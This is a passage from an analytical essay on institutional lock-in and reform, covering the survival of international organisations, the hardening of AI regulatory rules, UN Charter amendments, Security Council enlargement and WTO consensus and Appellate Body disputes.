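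In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In 2002, African governments replaced the Organisation of African Unity with the African Union and gave the new body a right the old one had lacked, to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

Mahoney and Thelen expect the kind of change to depend on whether defenders of the old rule can block its replacement and on how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing that old rule.

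| | Little freedom to interpret the rule | Much freedom to interpret the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

The minimum wage fits this scheme badly. Nobody can choose what $7.25 means, yet the rule drifted because the number was fixed in law while prices changed. A compute threshold could drift for the same reason. The scheme is more helpful in showing that reformers can still add a rule beside the old one when a veto player blocks an amendment.

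### How long do international organisations last?

If institutions become harder to change as they age, old ones should fail less often than young ones. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested what helps international organisations survive. They took a sample of 150 from the 534 in a standard dataset, chosen to represent regions and policy fields, and followed them from 1815 to 2014. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had ceased to exist, 16 had been replaced by a successor and 9 had become part of another organisation. The median survival time was about 65 years. The risk of failure was highest in the first 20 to 30 years and levelled off after about 40 years.

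Path dependence predicts this pattern, but the early failure of fragile organisations would also produce it. Suppose half of all organisations are fragile and have a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, while the rest are sturdy and have a 1 per cent chance. The average risk starts at 3 per cent. After 30 years most of the fragile ones have failed, and the average risk among the survivors is 1.9 per cent, although no organisation has become sturdier.

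Size made the clearest difference to survival. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff were much less likely to fail, and only four did, including the League of Nations. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that this is because staff find compromises between members, look for new tasks and lobby for funds. But they could find exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the rest had failed. They classed an organisation without exact numbers as small unless the literature pointed to a sizeable secretariat, which may exaggerate the effect of size. Governments may also give more staff to organisations they already intend to keep.

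Clauses meant to make treaties flexible, such as amendment procedures, withdrawal rights and sunset clauses, had no detectable effect on whether organisations survived. They may still help members correct mistakes, because the study did not measure whether organisations improved. Organisations that used majority voting were more likely to die in their first years than those that decided by consensus, but less likely to die after about a decade.

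Debre and Dijkstra also cite a larger count by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in which 218 of 561 organisations founded since 1815, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average. Almost half of them had merged with another body or been replaced by a successor, and technical organisations were especially likely to end this way. States often seem to find it easier to found a new organisation than to reform the old one. Organisations with many members lasted longer, even though a large membership usually makes amendment harder, so survival is a poor guide to whether an institution can be reformed.

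Gray examined international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and classed about 52 per cent as alive, 10 per cent as dead and 38 per cent as "zombies", which still operate but make little progress on their goals. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic bloc, stopped meeting in 1994 and did not meet in full again until 2012, yet a count of surviving organisations would include it for all of those years. Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract good staff and had the freedom to make policy. In a later brief for the United Nations University, she recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record to help governments notice stagnation before it becomes permanent.

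Replacing an institution rarely gives reformers a completely fresh start, because the old one may shape what follows. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, traced 26 major organisations that governments had terminated. Other bodies fully replaced 9 of them and took over parts of another 12, while 5 disappeared entirely. The International Institute of Agriculture in Rome effectively stopped work in 1939, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, founded in 1943, eventually moved its headquarters to the same city.

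A member can sometimes force an institution to reform by leaving it, but only if its absence hurts the others. According to the working paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave. But organisations that lost a dominant regional power tended to survive, and many of these powers came back, often after reforms.

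### What could make AI rules harden?

Pierson's mechanisms give reason to expect that AI institutions will become harder to change, but there is little evidence that this has happened. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms likely to shape AI's future, but its grounds are theoretical. Four things could plausibly produce increasing returns.

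Staff expertise is the explanation with the best support from other fields, given how well large secretariats survive. The British and American institutes employ specialists who would be hard to replace. The idea that their presence makes the institutes hard to change is still a conjecture, and the American centre's new names and mission are evidence against it. Expertise could also make reform easier, because staff who understand a rule may be the first to see its flaws. The International Monetary Fund's staff, for example, helped give it new work after the 2008 financial crisis.

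Shared test methods could create coordination effects. Nagar and Eaves mention that the American and British institutes have information-sharing agreements. Officials who want to compare results across countries or years have a reason to keep the same tests. No study appears to have measured this effect. Rapid progress in AI probably weakens it, since testers have to replace tests that have become too easy.

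Company compliance systems may also make AI laws harder to change, though this is conjecture. To comply with the California and New York laws, large developers have to set up procedures and hire people to run them. They might later resist a stricter rule that made this work obsolete, or a repeal that let new competitors avoid a cost they had already paid. Evidence for this would be a company defending a rule that it had opposed before spending money to comply.

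Copied legal definitions are the best documented of the four. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention use close versions of it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York put the same number into their laws later that year, so the threshold outlasted its original legal basis. Whether copying also makes the number harder to correct is unknown, but each legislature would have to amend its own copy.

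## Why has the UN Charter hardly been amended since 1945?

Both theories predict that the UN Charter will be very hard to change. Five states can veto any amendment, and governments have built on the text for 81 years. They have amended only four of its 111 articles, each time to change the size of a council or the number of votes a decision needs, and the last amendment took effect in 1973. Yet the most important amendment succeeded even though four of the five veto holders had declined to vote for it. Members have also changed how the UN works far more than they have changed its text.

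### The amendment rules

Chapter XVIII of the United Nations Charter sets out two amendment procedures. Under Article 108, two thirds of the members of the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, must adopt an amendment. Two thirds of the members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, the UN's body for peace and security (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). With 193 members, an amendment needs 129 votes and then 129 ratifications, so any 65 states can block it together, and any permanent member can block it alone. Once an amendment enters into force, it binds all members, including those that have not ratified it. The 1963 amendments, for example, applied to Honduras from 1965, although it did not ratify them until 1968.

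Article 109 allows a general conference to review the whole Charter. Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's 15 members can together call one, and no permanent member can veto the call. But the changes a conference recommends take effect only if two thirds of UN members ratify them, including all five permanent members of the Council, so any one of the five can block them by declining to ratify.

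The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists every amendment so far:

| Article | Change | Assembly adopted | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 and 27 | Security Council grows from 11 to 15 members; decisions need 9 votes instead of 7 | 17 December 1963 | 31 August 1965 |
| 61 | Economic and Social Council grows from 18 to 27 members | 17 December 1963 | 31 August 1965 |
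| 109 | Calling a review conference takes 9 Security Council votes instead of 7 | 20 December 1965 | 12 June 1968 |
| 61 | Economic and Social Council grows from 27 to 54 members | 20 December 1971 | 24 September 1973 |

The 1968 amendment was a technical correction. The enlargement of the Security Council had raised its majority from seven votes to nine, but Article 109 still required seven. Ratifying the change to that one number took two and a half years.

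### How the Security Council grew

The UN had 51 members in 1945 and 114 by early 1965, mainly because colonies had become independent. The number of African and Asian members rose from 13 to 61, more than half the total. The Security Council still had only six elected seats. Africa and Asia held two of them and shared a third with Eastern Europe. Competition was so strong that states split the two-year terms, as Jordan and Mali agreed to do from January 1965.

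Latin American governments and Spain first proposed a larger Council in 1956, partly because they feared that new UN members would take Latin American seats. The Soviet Union held up the proposal because it wanted the communist government in Beijing to take over China's seat from the Republic of China government in Taiwan before the Charter was amended.

In 1963 African and Asian states made their own proposal for four more elected seats on the Security Council. The UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963) records that the Soviet Union and France asked on the last day of the session to delay the vote until everyone agreed. Ethiopia's delegate answered that his side had already negotiated for more than six weeks and wanted to register its position. Egypt's delegate argued that talks with the great powers should come after the vote, to prepare for ratification. The Assembly then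 adopted the enlargement by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions, and asked members to ratify it by 1 September 1965.

| Permanent member | Vote in December 1963 | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February 1965 |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June 1965 |
| China (government in Taiwan) | For | 2 August 1965 |
| France | Against | 24 August 1965 |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August 1965 |

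The American reasons are the best documented, in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965). Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said that the United States had abstained because agreement on the numbers came too suddenly for it to study them properly. He recommended ratification because the veto would stay as it was and because African and Asian states would no longer accept the old division of seats. Without new seats, he argued, they would take seats held by America's friends.

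Rusk also reassured senators about votes. The United States, Britain, France and Taiwan had four seats. Two elected members from the Western group and two from Latin America would make eight, so Washington would need only one African or Asian vote to reach the required nine. On the old Council the same groups could reach the required seven without any African or Asian votes, so the amendment did weaken the American position. But this was a small loss compared with losing the existing seats, and the Senate approved the amendments by 71 votes to none.

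According to Rusk, Moscow never told Washington why it reversed its position. Its stated objection had been that no amendment could be lawful without Beijing's consent. The UN treaty record, *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, notes that Beijing later announced it would not object, which removed that reason. Sharei (2026) adds in *Reviving Article 109* that being the lone holdout against nearly the whole membership would have been politically damaging. This was probably true for France too, since it had objected to the lack of unanimity rather than to a larger Council, and three of the other four permanent members ratified before it did.

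### Does veto player theory explain the enlargement?

The theory gets the basic result right. The amendment took effect only after all five permanent members had consented, and it did not change their seats or vetoes. The process took nine years from the first proposals in 1956, but only 20 months from the General Assembly's vote.

The 1963 vote, however, was a bad guide to what the permanent members would accept. Only one of the five voted in favour, but all five later ratified the same text. A worsening status quo explains the ratifications better, because by 1965 keeping the old Council was no longer a comfortable option. Control of the agenda also mattered. The African and Asian states voted first and negotiated later, which left each permanent member with a fixed text, a deadline and a choice between yes and no.

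The theory does not explain why a similar attempt between 1979 and 1981 failed under the same ratification rule. The EUI's *The curious case of the United Nations security council expansion of 1963* (2025) describes Giovanni Mantilla's comparison of the two cases, which used the archives of six governments. He found that the African and Asian coalition was more united and skilful than the reluctant great powers in the 1960s, and that the reverse was true in 1979–81. Procedural tactics and chance also played a part. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that counting veto players is better for identifying hopeless proposals than for predicting which feasible ones will pass.

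### The review that never happened

Many smaller states disliked the veto in 1945, and the drafters offered them a review of the Charter. Under Article 109, paragraph 3, if no review conference had been held before the Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly, rather than the usual two thirds, could then call the conference with the votes of any seven Council members.

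The procedure partly worked in 1955. In November the Assembly decided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time" and created a committee of all members to choose the date. The Council agreed in December by nine votes to one, with the Soviet Union against and France abstaining, but neither could block the decision. The committee never agreed on a date. Sharei recounts that the Assembly renewed the committee's mandate six times between 1957 and 1965, then in 1967 kept it in existence with no deadline for a report.

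Governments had little reason to hurry into a conference on amending the Charter. The United States mainly wanted to end the veto over admitting new members, a change the Soviet Union would not accept. Several other governments, especially the Scandinavian ones, preferred to wait for a better political climate. Since all five permanent members had to ratify any changes, a conference looked likely to produce a public quarrel and no amendment.

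The review clause required a vote on whether to hold a review conference, but members could satisfy it by agreeing to one in principle and postponing it. The Charter stayed in force in the meantime, so the permanent members lost nothing by delay. In terms of veto player theory, the clause changed neither the status quo nor anyone's preferences, so the set of amendments that could pass (the winset) was the same after ten years as before. If the veto had lapsed in 1955 unless members renewed it, the permanent members would have had to bargain, but they would hardly have signed such a Charter.

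The review clause still had some use. Governments used the committee to discuss the size of the councils, and the Assembly cited the committee's conclusions and recommendations in its 1963 enlargement resolution. A review clause may do more good by keeping a forum open than by producing a review.

### Enlargement talks since 1993

In 1965 Rusk told senators that he expected perhaps 10 or 12 more UN members, but there are now 79 more. The Council's 15 seats equal 8 per cent of the 193 member states. That is a smaller share than the 10 per cent it had with 11 seats, when members decided to enlarge it to fix the same problem.

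The General Assembly set up a working group on enlarging the Security Council in December 1993. In 1997 the Assembly's president, Razali Ismail of Malaysia, proposed a Council of 24, with five new permanent members without a veto and four more elected ones. His plan included a review conference ten years after the change. Its early stages required the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, which is easier to reach than two thirds of all members. Opponents responded with a 1998 resolution that requires two thirds of all members for any decision on the subject. Three rival drafts followed in 2005, and none came to a vote. Since 2009 members have discussed enlargement in meetings called the intergovernmental negotiations.

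| Group | What it wants |
|---|---|
| G4 (Brazil, Germany, India, Japan) | New permanent and elected seats, with talks based on a written draft |
| African Group | At least two permanent seats, with the veto for as long as it exists, and more elected seats |
| Uniting for Consensus (Italy, Pakistan and others) | No new permanent seats; more elected seats, some with longer terms |
| China | More seats for developing countries, with priority for Africa; interest in rotating regional seats |

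In July 2026 the General Assembly passed the negotiations on Security Council reform on to its next session, which IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) calls an annual ritual. In September the G4 complained of 18 years without substantive results and welcomed the African Group's new model, according to Open Magazine's *18 Years of Talks, No Reform* (2026). The Assembly's new president, Khalilur Rahman, intends to lead the process, but the old disagreements about procedure continue. In Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, rejects deadlines, talks on a written draft and any rival forum. He also wants all five groups of issues, including the veto and regional representation, treated as a single package.

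Negotiating Security Council reform as a package lets states trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, but disagreement on any issue holds up the rest. The Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be “second-class”* (2026) reports that India calls deciding by consensus in these talks a disguised veto. The complaint has some force, because Article 108 requires two thirds of the members to adopt an amendment, while consensus lets any one of them prevent a draft from emerging.

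But a two-thirds vote would not be easy to win either. The seats added in 1963 were elected ones, which every African or Asian state could hope to hold in turn, whereas a permanent seat goes to one country for good, to its neighbours' disadvantage. Pakistan opposes a permanent seat for India, and Italy opposes one for Germany. New permanent seats could also make later amendments harder. Article 108 requires ratification by all the permanent members, so adding the six that the G4 proposed in 2005 would raise the number of states able to block an amendment from five to eleven, unless the new text provided otherwise.

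India also argues that any new permanent member must have the veto, and that the 1965 enlargement strengthened the five permanent members by adding only elected ones. But the enlargement raised the number of elected members whose votes the five need to pass a resolution from two to four.

### Should members call a review conference?

With enlargement stuck, some governments and campaigners have returned to Article 109. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*, an article by supporters, reports that Romania has called for using it and that Kyrgyzstan's president has told diplomats to prepare amendments. Sharei argues that no later vote withdrew the 1955 decision, and that the events of 1963 to 1965 show that a permanent member's opposition can fade once an amendment is awaiting ratification.

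The 1965 precedent is weaker than it looks because the permanent members kept their vetoes. Many of today's reformers want to limit the veto, and a state has much less reason to ratify a loss of its own power. Even calling the conference would be difficult. If all five permanent members voted against it, nine of the ten elected members would have to vote in favour. The blocs that disagree about enlargement would still disagree there.

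Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, concedes that the prospect of amendment may be bleak but still defends a review conference as a way to publicly pressure the five permanent members to respond to what other members want. This seems the better argument, though members can already apply such pressure in the General Assembly. The Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (2026) argues that better-designed talks could overcome the deadlock. Opening the whole Charter carries a modest risk that governments would weaken parts worth keeping, such as its commitments on human rights, because the ratification rule that blocks improvements would also block harmful changes.

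### Changing the UN without changing the text

UN members have made their largest changes by reinterpreting the Charter or adding procedures alongside it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls this "nonamendment reform" and recommends it because permanent members cannot veto it. The General Assembly also created its AI panel and dialogue through an ordinary resolution.

The oldest example concerns the veto. Under Article 27, the Council's substantive decisions need the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which seems to mean that all five must vote yes. Since 1946, however, the Council has not counted an abstention as a veto, so a permanent member can let a resolution pass without endorsing it. When members amended that sentence in 1963, they raised the required votes from seven to nine but left the misleading words in place. Together, these changes mean that the ten elected members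 can supply the nine votes themselves, and in December 1973 the Council adopted a resolution without any permanent member voting in favour.

New practices can also meet resistance, as happened with peacekeeping, which the Charter does not mention. In 1956, after Britain and France had joined Israel's attack on Egypt and vetoed action in the Council, the Assembly sent a force there within weeks. The Soviet Union argued that only the Council could create armed forces, and that seven years of existence had not made an illegal force legal. On the day the Assembly enlarged the Council, it also approved the force's 1964 budget by 77 votes to 11, with 20 abstentions, and the Soviet delegate announced that Moscow would not pay. By 1965 the dispute over unpaid contributions had brought the Assembly to a standstill. Peacekeeping survived and became a regular tool of the Council, but states could still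 withhold money from it even when they could not veto it.

The transfer of China's seat went further, because it removed a government that held a veto. In October 1971 the Assembly recognised Mao's government, which had controlled the mainland since 1949, as China's only lawful representative. The vote was 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, and the United States opposed the change. Members treated this as a question of which government represented an existing member, so it needed no ratification, but it still took 22 years. Article 23 still names the Republic of China as a permanent member, along with the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia took over in 1991.

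The most recent change, in April 2022, was small. Two months after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly decided by consensus to meet within ten working days of every veto to debate it. The rule makes a veto more awkward to cast but does not limit it. Permanent members cast eight vetoes in 2024, the most in any year since 1986, although the wars in Gaza and Ukraine gave them more occasions to do so. France and Mexico have proposed that the five permanent members voluntarily refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. By May 2026, 118 states supported the proposal, but France was the only permanent member that had promised to comply.

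## What happens when any WTO member can block a repair?

Five states can veto an amendment to the UN Charter. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules of international trade and hears disputes about them, any of the 166 members can veto almost any decision. One government has used this power to keep the WTO's appeals court closed since 2019, although nearly all the others want it open.

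### Consensus in practice, voting on paper

Under Article IX of the Marrakesh Agreement, the WTO's founding treaty of 1994, members decide by consensus, so a proposal passes if no member present formally objects. If consensus fails, the treaty requires a vote, in which each member has one vote and a majority of the votes cast is normally enough. In practice, members hardly ever vote. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) gives the admission of Ecuador in the mid-1990s as one of the exceptions.

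*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that the text of the WTO's predecessor, the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), mentioned only voting. Members got into the habit of deciding by consensus, and in 1994 they wrote that habit into the treaty that created the WTO. The new practice made a fairly flexible text rigid, whereas new practices at the UN have mostly helped members get around a rigid text.

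*Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) sets out the separate rules for amendments. Ministers first spend at least 90 days seeking consensus on whether to send an amendment to members for ratification. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can send it anyway. Most amendments that change members' rights take effect once two thirds of members have ratified them, and bind only those that did. But a few provisions, including the consensus rule and the amendment rules themselves, can change only if all 166 members ratify, which is unlikely.

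A three-quarters majority can also adopt an official interpretation of the treaty, but members may not use one to get around the amendment rules. Changes to the rules on disputes need consensus among ministers but no ratification.

### Why most members want to keep the veto

Most members defend consensus, and small and poor countries defend it most firmly. In May 2024, 46 members spoke in a debate on consensus in the General Council, the WTO's main standing body. The African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific group argued that consensus protects the weakest members from the strong. Rich countries have more votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank because they contribute more money, whereas at the WTO even a country as small as Samoa can in principle block a proposal from the United States.

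Van den Bossche, a former judge on the WTO's appeals court, says that members are more likely to obey rules they have all accepted. A government outvoted on a vital interest would probably ignore the result, and the WTO has no police to enforce it. Members inherited the expectation from GATT that a country would block a decision only when a vital interest was at stake.

In 2024, nine members, including Singapore, Norway and The Gambia, tried to turn this expectation into a pledge of "responsible consensus". Türkiye replied that it was unclear how the pledge would work, and the African Group objected to attaching any adjective to consensus. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, most developing countries have opposed any change to the practice.

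Consensus makes small countries less equal than it appears to. Only a member who is present can object, and small delegations can't attend every meeting. Several small delegations complained in October 2026 that there were too many meetings on WTO reform. The legal scholar Richard Steinberg argued in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) that the large traders draft the deals in private and then put pressure on anyone who resists. A small country that blocks a decision may lose aid or market access, while the United States can block a decision every month with little fear of punishment. Still, a small country has more influence under consensus than it would under votes weighted by trade, so its government has good reason to defend the rule.

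### How one member closed the appeals court

A panel rules first on a WTO dispute, and either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges, three of whom hear each case. Under GATT, the losing country could block a ruling. The WTO's founders reversed this, so a ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But they left the appointment of judges to ordinary consensus, so a seat stays empty if any member objects to filling it.

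American governments of both parties thought the judges had exceeded their powers. Stoler (2019), in *Crisis in the WTO Appellate Body*, quotes the treaty, which limits appeals to questions of law and forbids rulings that add to or diminish members' rights and obligations. American officials complained that the judges re-examined facts, treated their earlier rulings as precedent, missed the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals and went on hearing cases after their terms had ended. They were particularly angry about rulings against "zeroing", a method that raises duties on unfairly cheap imports by leaving sales made at fair prices out of the calculation.

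Members had few ways to correct the judges. Three quarters of them could have adopted an official interpretation, but they have never used that power. The judges' interpretations therefore stood, as those of the European Court of Justice had when European governments were deadlocked. The United States could not change the rules the judges were interpreting, so it blocked the appointment of new judges.

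In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term on the WTO's appeals court to a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang, because it disliked rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear new appeals. The United States did this by objecting to appointments as terms expired, without having to win a vote or amend any rules.

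Other members tried to meet the complaints. Chatham House records that in late 2018 the EU and 11 others, among them China, India and Canada, presented proposals on how the court should work. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that conceded many of the American points on deadlines, judges serving past their terms, and the review of facts. The United States rejected it, arguing that members first had to understand why the judges had departed from the existing rules. Howse writes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration kept the block and wanted to reconsider appeals as part of broader talks.

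In June 2022, ministers promised a working dispute system by 2024. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), by the former WTO official Peter Ungphakorn and the academic Robert Wolfe, records what followed. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, began coordinating talks in February 2023. That July, the United States circulated a paper that contained no proposals. Molina reportedly lost his post in February 2024, days before a ministerial conference, and his talks ended. Usha Dwarka-Canabady of Mauritius took over in May and made some progress, but members missed the deadline. Ungphakorn and Wolfe know of no progress since.

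The American position is hard to place on a scale like the one in the testing example. A country that wanted a milder court would accept some version of one, but the US rejection of Walker's draft suggests that Washington may prefer no court at all. If so, it will refuse every repair, at least until someone offers it something on another subject.

Members might be able to get past a block by voting. Van den Bossche counts 157 of the 166 members as supporters of the proposal to start appointments when the United States blocked it for the 86th time, in April 2025. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* has since reported the hundredth block. *Tensions Between Consensus and Voting in WTO Decision-Making*, by the American law firm Steptoe, stresses that the founding treaty recognises voting as the fallback. But the WTO's dispute rules require the body that appoints judges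 to act by consensus, so members would have to move the decision to the General Council, and lawyers disagree about whether they may. A vote would also set a precedent that any of the 157 might regret, and the United States would probably ignore judges appointed over its objection.

The closure has also weakened panel rulings, because a losing government can still file an appeal and a ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending. Wolff (2022) notes in *WTO 2025* that governments have kept appealing to a court that cannot hear them. This gives losing countries back the veto they had under GATT. Members still bring cases, and in November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on American duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). If Brazil wins, the United States can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

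### Appeals without the United States

The quickest repair came from a group of members acting on their own. In April 2020, less than five months after the court lost its quorum, the EU, China, Brazil, Canada and a dozen others launched the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They used an existing clause that lets two members settle a dispute by arbitration. Participants promise to send appeals between them to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. They didn't need other members to agree, because each participant bound only itself.

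The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over duties on frozen fries. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. The arrangement restores binding appeals among countries that already wanted them, but its arbitrators have heard very few appeals, and the United States and India have stayed out.

### Agreements among part of the membership

Members who want new rules have also tried to make them in smaller groups, through plurilateral agreements that bind only the members that join. Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty lists these agreements, but adding one requires a consensus of all members, including those it would not bind.

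The largest of these agreements would make it easier for foreign investors to deal with officials in developing countries. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) counts 131 participants in it, or 79 per cent of the WTO's members. They have proposed adding it to the WTO 12 times and failed each time, at least once because India alone objected. India argues that deals among some members undermine a system that belongs to all of them, and that investment is outside the WTO's remit. It also wants the WTO to settle older issues that matter to developing countries before taking up new ones.

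Van den Bossche is plainly frustrated by this, since the agreement would impose no obligation on India. But India's position makes sense as bargaining. If willing countries can always go ahead without India, it loses its means of making them negotiate about farming. In September 2026 India circulated a paper on safeguards for such agreements, so it may be ready to discuss terms.

Switzerland has suggested setting aside a member's objection when the agreement gives that member no duties and doesn't affect its interests, and the EU has made a similar proposal. Naidu doubts that members could do this by reinterpreting the treaty. Formally changing the Annex 4 rule would require every member to ratify the change, so India would have to agree to give up its own veto.

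In February 2025, 66 WTO members also asked to add an agreement on electronic commerce to Annex 4, but India, South Africa, Türkiye and a few others blocked them. The participants, now 67, decided to go ahead anyway, and the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to be the depositary, who keeps the signed text and records which governments have accepted it. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that in October the United States said she had no authority to do this for an agreement that members had blocked, and the EU said she did.

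WTO members don't need permission to sign a treaty outside the organisation. Administering the treaty is clerical work, but whether WTO staff may do it affects how much one member can obstruct the others. If they may, blocking an agreement does little more than keep it off an official list. If they may not, the participants also have to set up some administration of their own.

### Reform talks up to December 2026

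Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 and spent a day discussing reform without meaningful result. They could not even extend a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions (Trade β Blog, *The WTO conference was worse than we expected*, 2026). Cameroon's trade minister said they had run out of time. Six months later, his government observed that most ministers leave after about two days, before the decisions begin.

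In June the members divided the work into four tracks, each led by an ambassador: decision-making, development, unfair competition, and foundational issues such as non-discrimination. The ambassadors reported in October. The WTO (2026) described a shift towards more substantive discussion, while an expert quoted in Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) found the reports "soul destroying". The expert's view seems closer to the truth, because members were still discussing how to organise the discussion. In the talks on the appeals court, which continue separately, members had agreed in September that they needed to relearn the history of the dispute system. Many of the diplomats who knew it well have presumably moved on.

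In Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026), Petter Ølberg, the Norwegian ambassador who had led the reform talks before Yaoundé, answered "not really" when asked whether members were optimistic. On 30 November, Okonjo-Iweala told members that no negotiating area had returned to substantive negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). She wants results at the next ministerial conference, in 2028. Members plan to review the reform talks again on 9 December and hold their last General Council meeting of the year later that month.

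The veto also frustrates the United States. One of its priorities is to loosen the most-favoured-nation rule, which requires a member to offer every other member the terms it gives its most favoured trading partner. Any change to that rule needs every member's ratification, so other countries can block it just as the United States uses its own veto to keep the court closed. In principle, the United States could let the court reopen in exchange for a looser rule, but many small countries value equal treatment at least as much as they value the court.

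### What members have managed to change

WTO members have still agreed on three substantial changes to their treaties since 1995. In each case they adopted the text by consensus, and two thirds of them then had to ratify it.

| Change | On the agenda | Adopted | In force | Time taken | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to medicines | 2001 | 2005 | 2017 | 15 years | Waiver, then formal amendment |
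| Simpler customs procedures (trade facilitation) | 2004 | 2014 | 2017 | Over 12 years | New agreement added by amendment |
| Limits on fisheries subsidies | 2001 | 2022 | 2025 | Nearly 24 years | New agreement added by amendment |

The medicines amendment is the clearest case of WTO members fixing a mistake. The WTO's patent rules let a government authorise a local company to copy a patented medicine, but mainly for its own market, so countries without drug factories could not import the copies. Ministers recognised the problem in November 2001, and members waived the restriction in August 2003. The formal amendment took until January 2017, but the waiver was in force until then, so the slow ratification did little harm. Governments have barely used the new rules, though, and the only completed case is Canada's export of HIV medicine to Rwanda.

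The agreement on customs procedures shows how members can win over an objector with a concession on another issue. Ministers settled its content in December 2013, but in July 2014 India blocked its formal adoption, demanding better protection for its public food stocks. The United States and India reached a deal in November, the other members accepted it, and members adopted the customs agreement within weeks. Tsebelis leaves such side payments out of his model, but they are a normal way to get a text adopted at the WTO.

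The fisheries agreement passed partly because negotiators postponed the hardest subject, the subsidies that lead to overfishing. The agreement will lapse four years after it took effect unless members adopt fuller rules or the General Council decides otherwise, according to EconoTimes' *WTO Chief Urges 2027 Push to Turn Trade Talks Into Results* (2026).

### Leaving the old treaty

The creation of the WTO was the biggest reform in the history of the trading system, and the largest traders achieved it without amending GATT. Amending GATT's central commitments required every party's agreement. In the 1970s negotiators had written separate codes on matters such as subsidies, but few developing countries signed them.

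The next round of talks opened in 1986 and took on services, patents and a stronger dispute system. Many developing countries opposed parts of this agenda. American and European negotiators settled on a new treaty that countries had to accept as a single package. After the treaty took effect in 1995, the United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT, as Steinberg describes. A country that refused the package would have kept its rights under a treaty that its two biggest customers had left. Nearly all the GATT countries had joined the WTO by 1997.

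The example of the three states and their AI testing treaty shows why this works. The rule is at 40, and the lenient state, which wants 30, refuses any increase. Suppose the other two announce that they will leave and sign a new treaty at 55. The lenient state can no longer keep the rule at 40 and must choose between 55 and no treaty, which would mean no testing. No testing is 30 points from what it wants and 55 is only 25, so it joins. It still prefers 30 and still has its formal veto, but the threat has changed what happens if it refuses.

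But this works only if the other two are really willing to leave. If the lenient state's companies build the most capable models, very little would be tested under a treaty without that state, so it can safely ignore their threat.

Replacing an institution also carries mistakes into the new one. The patent rule that kept poor countries from importing medicines was part of the 1994 package, which countries had to accept whole, and correcting it took 15 years. The WTO's founders also kept many of GATT's habits, including decision by consensus. In *The Role of Consensus in GATT/WTO Decision-making*, Footer wrote that the WTO's most striking feature was how much of GATT's law and practice it preserved.

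### When is a threat to leave believable?

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy compared the IMF with the World Bank in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017). Governments founded both in 1944, with nearly the same members and similar voting rules. The IMF lends to countries in financial crisis, and the World Bank lends for development. Lipscy found that the World Bank adjusted members' voting shares more readily than the IMF did as their economies grew or shrank.

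He attributes the difference to the alternatives open to a dissatisfied member. Development lending has many providers, including regional banks and national aid agencies, so a rising power such as Japan in the 1970s and 1980s could plausibly take its money elsewhere. A lender for financial crises needs huge reserves and almost universal membership, which makes a rival much harder to build. The IMF's existing powers could therefore keep rising members waiting with less risk that they would turn to a rival.

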